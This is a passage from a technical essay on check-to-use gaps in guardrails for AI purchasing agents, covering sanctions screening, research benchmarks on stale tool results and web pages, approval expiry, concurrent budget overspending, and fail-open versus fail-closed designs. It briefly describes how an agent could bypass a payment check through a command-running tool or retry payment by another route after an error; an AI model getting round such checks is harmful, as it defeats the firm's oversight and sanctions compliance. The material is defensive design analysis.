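If the supplier had passed the check, the payment instruction would have gone out after 1.5 seconds with the parallel guardrail and after 4.5 seconds with either of the two safer options. But the blocking input guardrail delays every request, including a question about the price of heaters, while the guardrail on the payment tool delays only payments.

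The tool guardrail also checks the supplier the agent is about to pay. If the employee had asked the agent to find the cheapest heaters and buy forty, the request would not have named a supplier, so an input guardrail would have had nothing to look up. If the agent then spent six hours comparing offers, even a check at the start would have been six hours old when the agent paid. Input guardrails also run only for the first agent in a chain, so if that agent hands the purchase to a second one, the second agent's input guardrail does not run. OpenAI's guide recommends placing the check next to the tool that causes the side effect.

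Tool guardrails in the Agents SDK cover functions that the developer has written, but not some built-in tools, such as the one that runs commands on a computer. If an agent could use this tool to contact the bank directly, the payment would bypass the check, as the card withdrawal did at Wise. The firm can prevent this by giving only the payment tool access to the bank password.

The firm can recover some of the lost time by starting the lookup as soon as the agent knows the supplier. The agent can continue with steps it can undo, such as filling in an order form, while the payment tool waits for the result. In the example, a clean payment would then go out after 3.3 seconds instead of 4.5. If the agent takes much longer than that to reach the payment, the tool should repeat the lookup.

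The waiting tool also needs a time limit, or it could hang as Apple's computers did in 2020. When the limit passes, the tool should put the payment on hold and tell the agent that the check is incomplete. If the tool returned a general error instead, the agent might treat it as a technical fault and try to pay another way.

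## Experiments on language-model agents that act on old information

A guardrail on the payment tool shortens the check-to-use gap because it runs just before the money moves. Researchers have only recently begun to measure this gap in language-model agents and test fixes. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) sorted 39 papers on the security of agents' actions by topic and found only two mainly about check-to-use races. Rashidi traces these races to a broader design flaw, in which a permission is "checked once and trusted forever".

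Commercial agents have had this fault too. According to Rashidi, early versions of Claude Code could run code from an unfamiliar project before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic has since fixed this.

### The pause between two tool calls

An agent often reads information with one tool and acts on it with another. For example, it might find a free hour in a shared calendar, but a colleague could book that hour before the agent does. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces TOCTOU-Bench, a test for studying such cases. Its 66 tasks each need at least two tool calls and come from AgentDojo, an existing set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks.

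Lilienthal and Hong read the reference solution for every task and labelled 56 of the 66 as vulnerable, meaning that a later step relied on information that an earlier step had read and that could have changed since. The labels reflect their own judgement of where a change could cause trouble and do not measure how often it does.

They tried three defences on an agent that used GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

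- **Rewriting requests:** a language model reworded the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **Automatic detection:** GPT-4o read the descriptions of the tools and marked every pair that could form a risky check and use. Software then watched for these pairs. It found 25 percent of the vulnerable cases in the reference solutions and 14 percent in the agent's own plans.
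- **Tool fusing:** software replaced two risky calls with a single tool that does both jobs. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

Lilienthal and Hong think rewriting did little because the requests were too specific to allow a different plan. Detection was weak because the software had access only to the tools' descriptions, not to what the user wanted. Fusing worked much better because it removed the time the model needed to read the first result and choose the next call.

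With all three defences in place, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12 percent to 8 percent. Out of 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to about five, which could easily be chance. The 12 percent is also hard to reconcile with the hand labels, which marked 55 of the 66 plans as vulnerable. It may count only the cases that the software detected, since 14 percent of 55 is about eight. If so, both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

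Newer models plan differently and respond at different speeds, so the exact numbers may not hold today. Fusing the check and the use should still help, because it removes the model from the gap between them.

If the construction firm fused the sanctions lookup and the payment into one tool, it would work much like a guardrail on the payment tool. The agent could neither skip the check nor look at its result before paying, so the tool would need a fixed rule for a possible match, such as holding the payment. Lilienthal and Hong call a fused tool atomic, but it is atomic only from the agent's side, because the government can still publish a name during the 0.07 seconds that remain between the check and the payment.

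### Web pages that change before the click

Agents that work through a screen have a longer gap. They look at a page, decide what to do, and then click or type. Xu (2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds between observation and action for agents that operate a desktop computer.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents that can use a browser. They built nine test pages that changed while the agent was choosing its next step, and added five real websites. The changes were of three kinds:

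| Change on the page | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link the agent is about to click | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket goes from $500 to $700 after the user set a limit of $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes identified a button by its place in the page's code instead of its position on the screen, so they still reached the right button when a pop-up covered it. This did not help when the button stayed the same but the price next to it changed. All ten agents also failed the data case in which an item sold out after the agent had looked.

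Jiang and colleagues then tried two remedies on one of the agents, a sample application from OpenAI. The first, a warning in the agent's instructions to be careful about page updates, made no measurable difference. The agent still chose its action from the old page and carried it out on the new one. The second was a form of revalidation, in which software recorded every relevant change to the page while the agent was deciding and checked that record just before the click. If anything had changed, the software cancelled the action and alerted the user. With this remedy, failures fell from all 14 cases to none, over ten runs of each case.

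The remaining gap was about 0.13 seconds, compared with around ten seconds of planning, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. This is a good result for so little added time, but the score counts only failures, so software that cancelled every action would also have scored zero. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that rotating adverts and other harmless changes can cause unnecessary stops. On a busy shopping site, an agent might need several attempts to complete a purchase.

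They would prefer browsers to accept an action together with a condition, as in a compare-and-swap operation, and to refuse the action if the condition no longer holds. For example, an agent could tell the browser to click Buy only if the price is still $500.

For the heater order, this kind of check would detect that the supplier had raised its price, but not that the government had sanctioned the supplier or that a regulator had recalled the heater, because neither event would necessarily change the supplier's page.

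### How long an approval stays correct

Repeating a check takes time, and some checks are slow. If a guardrail needs two seconds to approve an action in a system that changes every quarter of a second, its approval is eight steps old when the system uses it. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) used five simulators of systems that adjust themselves while running, and studied how often correct approvals had become wrong by the time the system used them. The paper also presents a rule that estimates how long each approval will last and discards it after that.

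| Simulated system | Correct approvals that expired within eight steps | With the lifetime rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT, a wireless sensor network | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| SimTune, cloud resource management | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| mRUBiS, an online marketplace that repairs itself | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| SWITCH, image recognition | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| SimDex, job dispatch | 3.4% | 0.6% |

The rule divides the safety margin by how fast the system has been moving:

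lifetime = margin / recent volatility, up to a fixed maximum.

The margin m is the distance between the current value z and the limit θ. If z has to stay below the limit, m = θ − z. The volatility v is a running average of recent changes, in which the newest change has a weight of 10 percent:

v(now) = 0.1 × |z(now) − z(before)| + 0.9 × v(before).

In the sensor network, for example, the limit on lost messages is 10 percent. Suppose the network is losing 6 percent, which leaves a margin of 4 percentage points, and that figure has recently changed by 0.4 points per step. The estimated lifetime is 4 / 0.4 = 10 steps, so an approval that will be eight steps old is acceptable. If the figure had changed by 0.8 points per step, the estimated lifetime would be five steps, and the system would discard the approval and use a safe fallback.

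A low expiry rate does not prove that the rule is useful, since a rule that discarded nearly every approval would also have one. Shraga and colleagues tested usefulness only in the sensor network. The lifetime rule did as well there as using every approval (both averaged a score of −960), whereas giving every approval the same fixed deadline lowered the score to −1,200. Most caches use a fixed deadline, so this comparison is encouraging, but it comes from a single simulator.

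A verdict's age alone was also a poor predictor of whether it had changed. In DeltaIoT and SimTune, about 48 percent of all verdicts, including refusals, had changed after one step, and that share differed little after longer waits.

A fixed program, not a language model, issued the approvals in the main experiment. In a separate test on the sensor network, four language models acted as the guardrail, and between 11.5 and 36.8 percent of their approvals were wrong at the time of use. Some of these were probably already wrong when issued. Nobody has yet tested the lifetime rule on a language model's approvals.

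### Why the lifetime formula does not fit a list

Shraga and colleagues say that their method needs a meaningful margin and that an abrupt change can outpace it. A sanctions list has no meaningful margin. Let z be 0 while the supplier is off the list and 1 once it is on, with a limit of 0.5. Every day before the designation, the margin is 0.5 and the volatility is zero. Dividing by zero would give an infinite lifetime, so the formula substitutes a small minimum for the volatility and caps the result at the maximum. The supplier therefore gets the same lifetime on the day before its designation as on any earlier day, which amounts to the kind of fixed deadline the formula was meant to improve on.

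A firm can still base that deadline on how often suppliers are sanctioned. If a share λ of suppliers becomes sanctioned each year, a payment that relies on an approval t years old has a chance of about λt of going to a sanctioned supplier. In an invented example, λ is 1 in 2,000 and the firm makes 50,000 payments a year. If every payment relied on a 30-day-old approval, about two a year would go to sanctioned suppliers. With day-old approvals, there would be about one every 15 years.

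This estimate assumes that designations arrive at a steady rate, but governments often announce many at once, as they did after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A firm could shorten the deadline during such periods, or for suppliers in the countries concerned.

Ownership is partly an exception. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company gets closer to the threshold when sanctioned persons raise their share from 30 to 45 percent. But owners often sell shares in large blocks, and a single sale can bring the sanctioned share to 50 percent or more without warning.

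### Two correct approvals that overspend together

A budget does have a margin that shrinks, and the firm controls it. It can still go wrong if several agents draw on it at once. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give an example in which a team has a daily limit of 10 credits and has already spent 9:

1. Agent A asks to transfer 1 credit. The guardrail calculates 9 + 1 = 10 and approves.
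2. Before the system records that transfer, agent B asks to transfer 1 credit from a different account. The guardrail again calculates 9 + 1 = 10 and approves.
3. Both transfers go through, and the team has spent 11 credits.

Each check was correct for the data it used. The conflict is in the shared total, but the two transfers change different accounts, so a database that checked only for conflicting changes to accounts would not detect it.

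The overspend grows with the number of agents. If r is left in the budget and n agents each get approval to spend an amount a before the system records any of the spending, they exceed the budget by na − r. For example, if a construction firm has £5,000 left and ten agents each order £5,000 of heaters, the firm could overspend by £45,000, even though each order was within the budget when the guardrail checked it.

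Peng and Wu tested the gap between check and use with 256 simultaneous transfers and a budget with enough for 50. Guardrails that checked first and recorded the spending later let through about 80. Their prototype, MasuGate, let through exactly 50. It treats the check and the transfer as one protected operation, and other transfers from the same budget have to wait until it finishes.

Human approval makes the gap much longer. Suppose agent A's transfer needs a manager's signature, and agent B spends the last credit while the manager is reading the request. The manager then approves a transfer that no longer fits the budget. Peng and Wu compared three ways to deal with this:

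| Method | What happens to agent A's approved transfer | What happens to agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Check again after the approval | The system refuses it | Its transfer goes through |
| Lock the budget until the manager decides | It goes through | It waits, and the system then refuses it |
| Reserve agent A's credit in advance | It goes through | The system refuses it at once |

In a larger test with many pending approvals, checking again prevented overspending but voided every approval, because a competing transfer always went through first. Locks and reservations preserved all the approvals but slowed unrelated work when the system was busy, locks more than reservations. For a firm's own budget, a reservation seems best, because it doesn't waste the manager's time and the other agent learns immediately that it has to look elsewhere.

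Peng and Wu also ran a purchasing test with shared budgets and stock, using scripted agents without a language model. MasuGate completed about 71 purchases on average, all of them valid. Existing guardrail toolkits did worse. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed about 72, of which 13 were invalid by the time they went through, and Omnigent completed about 108, of which 41 were invalid. The Microsoft toolkit did keep every agent within its personal daily limit, because its built-in cost guard checks the limit and deducts the cost in one step. Its errors involved team budgets and stock, where it made the decision before updating the database.

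MasuGate's guarantee holds only if every change to the data goes through it. The firm can arrange that for its budget, and perhaps for heaters in its own warehouse. But it cannot keep a supplier's legal status from changing while a manager decides, so for a sanctions list, checking again after the approval is the only one of the three methods it can use, even though the second check sometimes overrides the manager's approval.

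### Blocking an outdated action does not produce the right one

A guardrail that refuses every outdated action would be safe but might leave the work undone. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) therefore scored teams of agents on both avoiding forbidden actions and completing permitted ones. In part of this work, the policy changed after an agent had read it. They tested each method on 240 cases, and the current policy permitted the action in 120 of them.

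| Method | Violations, of 240 | Permitted actions completed, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| **Test A** | | |
| Follow the stored policy | 120 | 0 |
| Reread the policy, then decide | 1 | 120 |
| Reread, decide, then check versions | 0 | 83 |
| **Test B** | | |
| Block the outdated proposal | 0 | 0 |
| Block it and ask the agent once for a new one | 0 | 0 |
| Reread the policy, then decide | 0 | 120 |

The stored policy gave the opposite answer to the current one in every case, so agents that followed it were always wrong. The 120 violations therefore result from the test's design and do not show how often stored policies cause violations in practice. The comparison with rereading is more informative, because rereading the policy cut violations from 120 to 1 without losing any permitted action.

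Test B shows why blocking an outdated plan is not enough. Suppose that on Monday the agent plans to order nothing because the heater supplier is on the sanctions list, and on Tuesday the government removes the supplier from the list. A guardrail can detect that the plan is outdated and reject it, but the firm still has no heaters. The agent has to read the current list and make a new plan.

Asking the agents to correct their proposals did not work either. Each agent got a message explaining the mismatch and one chance to try again. About 79 percent of the new proposals were valid, but none also had the correct version number and record of sources, so the system accepted none of them.

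Bookkeeping also explains much of the loss in Test A. The version check removed the last violation but blocked 37 permitted actions. It required each proposal to correctly identify the policy version, the action and the information behind it, and only 170 of the 240 did. In another experiment in the same paper, language models wrote complete records of where information came from in 69 percent of cases, while ordinary software did so in all cases. The construction firm should therefore have its payment software, rather than the model, attach the list version to each approval.

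### Authority epochs and version-bound approvals

An agent's permissions can also change while an order is waiting. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a counter, called an authority epoch, that goes up by one whenever those permissions change in any way. Every approval records the epoch in which the agent received it.

Shajari's example is an agent that trades shares:

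1. The system approves an order under epoch 41 and puts it in a queue.
2. New evidence, for example that the market has become much more volatile than in the agent's tests, lowers the agent's trading limit. The epoch becomes 42.
3. The software that sends orders to the broker sees that the order belongs to epoch 41 and rejects it.
4. If the agent still wants to trade, the order needs full approval under epoch 42.

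In this example, the policy allowed the agent to trade freely only under conditions like those in its tests. Conditions then changed, but nobody edited the policy, so a system that cancelled approvals only after someone edited a rule would have sent the order.

Shajari keeps a separate version number for facts that matter to a particular action. At the construction firm, cutting the agent's spending limit would start a new epoch and affect all its waiting orders. A change to the heater supplier's record would raise only the version number that heater orders depend on. Without this separation, a change to one supplier's record would void every waiting order.

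For sanctions lists, it matters a great deal what gets a version number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government changes its list every two days on average and an order takes one day to get through the firm's approval process. If each approval is tied to a version of the whole list, the chance that it lapses before use is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent. Managers would spend much of their time reapproving orders and would probably stop reading them.

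The firm can avoid this by letting software renew approvals. When a new version arrives, the software checks the changed entries for possible matches with suppliers in waiting orders. If it finds none, it issues a new approval under the new version; otherwise, it sends the order back to a manager. The version also has to cover ownership data. In the Okko case, the missing fact was in the ownership records, so an approval tied only to the sanctions list would have looked up to date after a fresh screening.

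The evidence for Shajari's design is limited to scripted scenarios in one trading system with a simulated broker, in which the software rejected outdated orders as intended. Shajari claims only that the implementation works in one domain, not that the approach prevents harm in general. The comparison also gives no protection once the payment is in the bank's queue.

### An old rule that checked too many customers

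The only case here from a working business concerns a rule that was too strict. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity of people applying for a consumer credit product. The agents look up the company's policy to decide which checks each applicant needs.

The compliance team changed the policy so that applicants above a certain credit score no longer needed an extra identity check. An automated feed delivered the new policy, but the agents could not use it until someone approved it, so they kept sending these applicants through the check. Neither the agents nor the monitoring software detected the problem. Internal auditors found it later, and Guda and colleagues write that it could have raised concerns under American rules against unfair treatment of consumers.

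The useful warning sign was that a newer document had arrived and was waiting for approval. A version number would not have helped, because the old policy was still the newest approved one. Guda and colleagues are inconsistent about the approval step, blaming it for the delay in one place and describing it as a remedy for the failure in another.

They propose using this sign to trigger a hold. If a new policy is waiting for approval, the system should stop applying the old one to the affected cases and send them to a person. A hold may be the wrong choice here, because human review at this company could take up to a week, and many applicants would surely prefer an extra identity check to the wait. If the new policy had been stricter than the old one, a hold would make more sense, because the company would otherwise be approving people it should have checked. A faster approval step would help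 in both situations.

Testing removals from a sanctions list before applying them causes the same kind of delay. Customers who face an unnecessary check may not know that the rules have changed, so a firm cannot rely on complaints to reveal the error.

### No test yet with an outside list

None of these studies tests an agent against a sanctions list, a list of revoked credentials or a recall database. The website tests come closest, because the seller, not the agent, controls the price, but the agent could have seen the new price by looking at the page again. Zhang and colleagues likewise gave their agents direct access to the current policy, and Peng and Wu's budgets were in a database that the guardrail controlled.

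This matters most for the finding that rereading nearly eliminates violations. Rereading works only if it returns the current answer, and a firm usually rereads its own copy of the list. Suppose the copy is always 24 hours behind and the government sanctioned the supplier at a random moment in the 48 hours before the payment. Rereading the copy just before paying would miss any designation less than 24 hours old, so in half of such cases the agent would still pay a sanctioned company.

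A direct test would not be hard to build. Researchers could give an agent purchasing tasks and a simulated government list of sanctioned suppliers, add and remove suppliers at random times, and delay updates to the agent's copy by a known time. They could also make the list unavailable in some runs and have it return an empty reply in others. They should count permitted purchases as well as forbidden ones, as Zhang and colleagues did, because an agent that buys nothing would also make no forbidden purchases.

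## What the cases share, and when to fail open, fail closed or hold

Nobody has tested an agent against an outside list, so the choice between failing open, failing closed and holding has to rest on cases from other systems and some arithmetic. Another bank belongs among those cases because it chose to keep paying during an outage.

On 15 August 2023, the Bank of Ireland's app and online banking went down for hours, but its cards and cash machines kept working. The bank's priority was to let customers get cash and pay for daily needs, chief executive Myles O'Grady explains in The Journal's *Bank of Ireland chief apologises for 'significant technical outage' on Tuesday* (2023). Customers could not see their balances, and some withdrew money they did not have. An Associated Press report in Business Standard says they could take out up to €500 with a card, or transfer money to another account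 and withdraw up to €1,000. Word spread on social media, and queues formed at cash machines. DW's *Bank of Ireland fixes 'free money' glitch after ATM rush* (2023) reports that the bank treated the excess as overdrafts, so customers still owed it.

| Case | What went stale or failed | How long | What the system did | Who bore the harm | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okko payments | Ownership data | At least 29 days | Paid | The sanctions' aims; both firms, through penalties | No |
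| MidFirst | Monthly rescreening | 14 days | Paid | The sanctions' aims | No |
| Wise | Review of an alert | 5 days | Left the card active | The sanctions' aims | No |
| Payoneer | Review queue | Backlogs within a five-year period | Released payments | The sanctions' aims; Payoneer, through a settlement | No |
| Vanquis | Review of an alert | 8 days | Left the account open | The sanctions' aims | No |
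| Starling | A screening setting | 5½ years | Found no match | The sanctions' aims; Starling, through a fine | Only for money still in an account |
| ByHeart formula | Removal from shelves | 18 days or more | Left cans on shelves | Families who bought it | Only until a baby drank it |
| GlobalSign | Revocation answers | Hours, then up to 4 days in stored copies | Blocked good websites | Websites and visitors | Yes, with new certificates |
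| Apple's app check | A slow server | One to several hours | Waited | Mac users | Yes, apart from lost time |
| AWS | A check on a DNS plan | Over 14 hours | Applied the old plan | AWS customers | Yes, apart from lost time |
| Google Cloud | Quota check | About 3 hours | Refused requests | Customers and their users | Yes, apart from lost time |
| Cloudflare | Bot-detection file | About 3 hours | Refused requests | Websites and visitors | Yes, apart from lost time |
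| Bank of Ireland | Digital banking and balances | Hours | Kept paying | Overdrawn customers and the bank | Yes, as a debt |

The failures that stopped innocent people mostly ended within hours, while those that let something through mostly lasted from five days to several years. The Bank of Ireland is the exception, probably because crowds at cash machines are hard to miss. As Saltzer and Schroeder predicted, people who cannot use a service complain, but a listed customer whose card still works does not. The comparison is somewhat unfair because regulators rarely publish cases in which a bank let one payment through and corrected the fault an hour later. Still, it suggests that a firm should expect to find a fault that blocks people much sooner than one that lets something through.

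### A cost model for old data

A guardrail with old data can proceed or wait. Let r be the yearly rate at which counterparties of a certain kind are newly listed, and let a be the age of the data, in years, when the action takes effect. If listings arrive at a steady rate, the chance of a missed listing is

p = 1 − e^(−ra),

which is almost equal to ra, the earlier estimate for old approvals, when it is small. Let H be the harm from one wrong action and W the cost of waiting for fresh data. The guardrail should proceed only if

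p × H < W.

Solving for a gives the oldest data it should accept:

a = −ln(1 − W/H) / r, or about W / (rH) if W is much smaller than H.

Past penalties give a rough idea of H for a sanctions breach. Payoneer paid about $1.75 for every dollar of its apparent violations, although OFAC put the legal maximum at $654 million. The two Okko penalties came to about 87 pence for every pound paid.

Suppose an outage has left the construction firm with a two-day-old copy of the sanctions list, and the agent has two purchases to make (the numbers here are invented). The first is £80 of extension leads from a shop that gives refunds. A mistake would cost £20 in time and postage, and waiting would cost £2. The second is an irrevocable £400,000 transfer for heating plant. A mistake would cost £500,000, and waiting would cost £20. The chance of being sanctioned in a year is 1 in 2,000 for an ordinary supplier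 and 1 in 50 for a supplier in an industry that governments are actively sanctioning.

| Purchase | Supplier | Chance of a missed listing | Expected harm | Decision | Oldest acceptable data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £80, refundable | Ordinary | 1 in 365,000 | £0.00005 | Proceed | 211 years |
| £80, refundable | High-risk | 1 in 9,125 | £0.002 | Proceed | 5.3 years |
| £400,000, irrevocable | Ordinary | 1 in 365,000 | £1.37 | Proceed | 29 days |
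| £400,000, irrevocable | High-risk | 1 in 9,125 | £54.79 | Hold | 17.5 hours |

The model's ordering is right, but it allows a sanctions list to be 211 years old, which no compliance officer would accept. Several of its assumptions are wrong and make old data look safer than they are.

### What the model leaves out

**Listed parties may move money at once.** In the model, payments are no more likely just after a listing than at any other time. At MidFirst, excluding transfers between one customer's own accounts, 95 percent of the money moved in the first 5 hours and 12 minutes of a two-week period, about 60 times the average rate. If payments to newly listed suppliers were as concentrated, the expected harm from the large payment to the ordinary supplier would rise from £1.37 to £82, and the guardrail should hold that payment. The maximum acceptable age of the data for the high-risk supplier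 would fall from 17.5 hours to about 18 minutes. A factor of 60 is probably too high for the construction firm, because a supplier cannot empty a buyer's account. But a supplier can press for immediate payment, and an agent might agree.

**Someone may have caused the outage.** Let q be the chance that somebody disabled the check to get this particular payment through. The chance of a wrong payment is then

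q + (1 − q) × p.

Even if q is only 1 in 10,000, the expected harm from the large payment to the ordinary supplier is about £51, nearly all of it from q. A guardrail that is known to fail open also raises q, because people then have a reason to attack the checking service. If the guardrail falls back on its last good copy of the list instead, an attack helps only suppliers listed since that copy was made, and if it holds, the attacker gains only the disruption.

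**One outage affects many actions.** The number of actions affected matters to the choice between proceeding and waiting, because neither the harm from wrong actions nor the harm from waiting grows in proportion to it. The forty invoices of one newly listed supplier all become wrong to pay at the same moment, and regulators judge a pattern more severely than a single lapse. OFSI counted it in Vanquis's favour that its breaches looked isolated. An outage can also increase the number of actions, as it did at the Bank of Ireland, where limits applied to each customer and the total depended on how many people heard the news. Holding one order is a nuisance, but holding 250 could stop work on several building sites.

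**Under strict liability, no amount is small enough to be safe.** The £20 of harm in the first two rows covers returning the extension leads but leaves out the sanctions breach. OFSI published reports on Wise for a breach involving £250 and on Vanquis for one involving £208.99. In the Vanquis report, OFSI explains that even small sums carry a risk "of direct terrorist financing" under counter-terrorism sanctions. If investigating and reporting a breach costs at least £10,000 (an invented figure), the maximum acceptable age of the data for the £80 purchase falls from 211 years to 146 days for the ordinary supplier, and from 5.3 years to under four days for the high-risk one. If payments are bunched as they were at MidFirst, the four-day limit falls to about an hour and a half.

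The law also does not let a firm weigh a breach against the harm from waiting. Even a small payment to a listed supplier is prohibited. A firm can therefore use the model to decide how often to refresh its data, but not to justify a payment once the guardrail has found a match. Regulators accept the first use to some extent. OFAC says that a bank should decide how often to screen its customers based on its own risk assessment, though it said this in the same document in which it found MidFirst in violation.

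Finally, *a* is the age of the oldest data the answer depends on, which in the Okko case was the ownership record. No age would have described the fault at Starling, because the software ignored most of the list.

### The case for each default

Card payments provide the best evidence for failing open. Visa's *Smarter STIP* describes a Canadian payment processor that went offline for eight hours on 15 February 2019, causing all 600,000 transactions in that period to be declined. Card-issuing banks normally approve about 93 percent of transactions, so roughly 558,000 of these would normally have been approved and only 42,000 declined. Visa adds that most ordinary declines are for reasons such as insufficient funds, and only a small portion are for suspected fraud. It counts 101 million transactions a year that arrive while the bank is unavailable. An outage can also affect companies that never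 chose the checking service. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that the outage affected Spotify, for example.

Most sanctions alerts are false too. According to the FCA's figures, when Starling rechecked its old payments, about one in five produced an alert, and the bank reported "a number of" potential breaches. A firm that held every flagged payment for a week would mostly delay legitimate payments involving people with common names.

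These arguments are strong where a mistake costs money that someone can recover or has agreed to lose. They are weaker for sanctions, where the harm falls on people outside the transaction. The high rate of false alerts is a reason to review alerts faster and match names better, but a weak reason to skip the check, because during an outage the guardrail cannot identify which payments would have produced an alert.

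Failing closed, on the other hand, means that an attacker gains nothing by breaking the check. It also prevents irreversible harm, makes the fault visible within hours, and pressures whoever runs the check to keep it running.

The usual objection to failing closed is that people find ways around a service that blocks them. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) printed questions for affected companies to ask themselves, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, who had approved emergency changes, and whether anyone planned to undo them. A site manager whose heater order is stuck in a queue may pay with a personal card, leaving the firm with no check and no record. Failing closed can also do serious harm if the purchase is urgent, and the pressure to repair the check may become pressure to switch it off.

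Failing open seems right for actions that the firm can undo and that give nobody a reason to attack the check, such as comparing prices. For irrevocable payments, it is better to hold, with a time limit after which a person must decide. Refusing outright makes sense when the guardrail has found a match or when a late purchase would be useless. A hold is less disruptive than a refusal, so staff have less reason to bypass it, as long as they can see the queue and reach someone who can release an urgent order.

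### Stand-in approval at card networks

Card networks have long had rules for the case where the body that should decide is unreachable. When a customer pays by card, the shop's bank sends a request through the network to the bank that issued the card. If the issuer does not answer in time, the network decides in its place, which is called stand-in processing. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) set out how this works:

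- Issuers must take part, and the issuer is liable for every transaction the stand-in service approves.
- Each type of card has a cumulative daily limit. The issuer may raise this limit but may not set it below Mastercard's default.
- Checks that do not need the issuer continue, such as verifying the code that a card's chip generates.
- If Mastercard detects fraud on a group of cards, it may decline some or all of their transactions.
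- An issuer may have all requests declined where stand-in processing "does not apply for regulatory reasons".

Mastercard also offers to store a spending limit for each card in advance, and lets the bank prepare separate settings for planned maintenance and for cyberattacks.

This is failing open with a known maximum loss. If N cards each have a daily limit L, the issuer can lose at most N × L a day, and it has agreed to bear that loss. The Bank of Ireland's limits worked similarly. An agent's cap must apply to the total of its purchases, since otherwise the agent could split a large order into many small ones. If several agents share a cap, each must reserve its part before spending it.

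Before October 2020, stand-in approval followed fixed rules that accepted only about 67 percent of transactions. If that rate applied to all 101 million, the rules declined about 26 million purchases a year that banks would normally have approved. Visa then introduced a model that predicts the issuer's decision from each card's history, and reports that it matches issuers' decisions more than 95 percent of the time. That figure is Visa's claim about its own product, and it is less impressive than it sounds because approving everything would match about 93 percent of decisions.

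Predicting a decision from past behaviour would not work for sanctions, because a designation does not change a supplier's payment history. A firm can reasonably use capped stand-in approval for financial questions, such as whether an order fits the budget, or for commercial risks, such as buying from an unauthorised dealer. For sanctions, the networks' exception for regulatory reasons is the better precedent, although Mastercard's rule does not specify which regulations it covers.

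### Safe Browsing and the speed of the threat

Another option between failing open and failing closed is to keep using the last good copy of a list until it reaches an age limit. Google's list of dangerous websites, Safe Browsing, shows why that limit should depend on how long the threats last. Chrome checks sites against the list and warns the user of a match. By default, it used to check a copy on the user's device that it refreshed every 30 to 60 minutes. Google (2024) found that most unsafe sites now exist for less than ten minutes, so many disappeared before Chrome next refreshed its copy.

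Suppose Google lists a site as soon as it appears, the site lasts L minutes, and the browser refreshes its copy every T minutes, with T longer than L. The next refresh is equally likely to come at any time in the next T minutes. It comes before the site disappears with a probability of L/T, and then covers half of the site's life on average. The copy therefore protects users for an average share of

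L / (2T)

of the site's life. For a ten-minute site, this is 17 percent with a refresh every 30 minutes and 8 percent with one every hour.

In March 2024, Chrome switched its default setting to live lookups. Li and Bawa (2024), in *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*, give the same reason, that detecting a threat can be "a matter of minutes". Before opening a site, Chrome now takes these steps:

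1. It looks in a small store of recent results on the device.
2. If it finds no answer there, it computes a fingerprint of the web address and encrypts a short piece of it.
3. It sends this piece to a relay run by Fastly, which removes the user's internet address and passes the rest to Google.
4. Google decrypts the piece and compares it with the current list on its server.

Fastly can tell who sent a lookup but can't read it, while Google can read the lookup without knowing who sent it. This addresses the privacy concern that led Let's Encrypt to end live queries about certificates. If several lookups in a row fail, Chrome temporarily goes back to its local list. An attacker who blocks lookups can therefore still hide a new site, but not one already on the list.

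Certificate checks moved in the opposite direction, from live queries to a complete local list. Both changes make sense. A revocation can matter for months, so a 12-hour-old copy misses little, and Mozilla found a way to fit all revocations on a user's computer. Google's list of unsafe sites grows too quickly for some devices and goes out of date within minutes.

A firm should match its refresh interval to how fast the harm happens, which for payments means minutes. Sanctions entries usually last for years, so by the formula above a daily copy would cover nearly all of an entry's life, but at MidFirst the money left in about five hours. A recalled heater is dangerous for as long as someone uses it, so refreshing a recall list daily is usually enough.

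Google was also working on a way to load pages while the live check runs. This is reasonable for a web page, because a warning may still arrive before the user has typed in a password, but a payment leaves no time for a late warning.

### Taking reversible steps first

An agent can often keep working while a check is down by starting with the steps it can undo. It can compare offers, ask the supplier to set heaters aside, fill in the order form and leave the payment until last. By then the check may be working again.

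Card payments already have a version of this, called preauthorisation. When a sale is not yet certain, for example because the goods might be out of stock, the shop asks the bank to approve an amount. It then normally has up to 30 days to collect the money. A firm that orders this way gains some time for its checks. But the shop decides when to collect, so the firm cannot rely on preauthorisation to withhold money from a newly sanctioned supplier.

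With recalls, the harm comes from using the product. A heater in a sealed box is very unlikely to start a fire, so the agent can buy refundable heaters while the recall database is down, as long as someone keeps them boxed until the check is complete.

### A design for the purchasing agent

The construction firm's agent depends on three lists, and each needs its own rules. The times and amounts below are proposals, not regulatory requirements.

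| | Sanctions list and ownership data | Revoked dealer credentials | Recall notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refresh trigger** | The government's email alerts, a query every 5 minutes, and a live query before each payment | The manufacturer's revocation events and an hourly query | A daily query, manufacturers' notices, and a live query before each order |
| **Maximum age** | 15 minutes for the list, 1 day for ownership data | 1 hour; the credential itself expires after a week | 1 day |
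| **Point of revalidation** | Inside the payment tool, just before the instruction goes to the bank, and again when a hold ends | Before the order and before the payment | Before the order, on delivery with the lot numbers, and before first use |
| **Outage behaviour** | Stop the payment if the last copy has a match; otherwise hold once the copy is too old | Accept the last good answer for up to 24 hours, within a total cap of £2,000 a day; then hold | Buy only refundable goods and keep them boxed; hold everything else |
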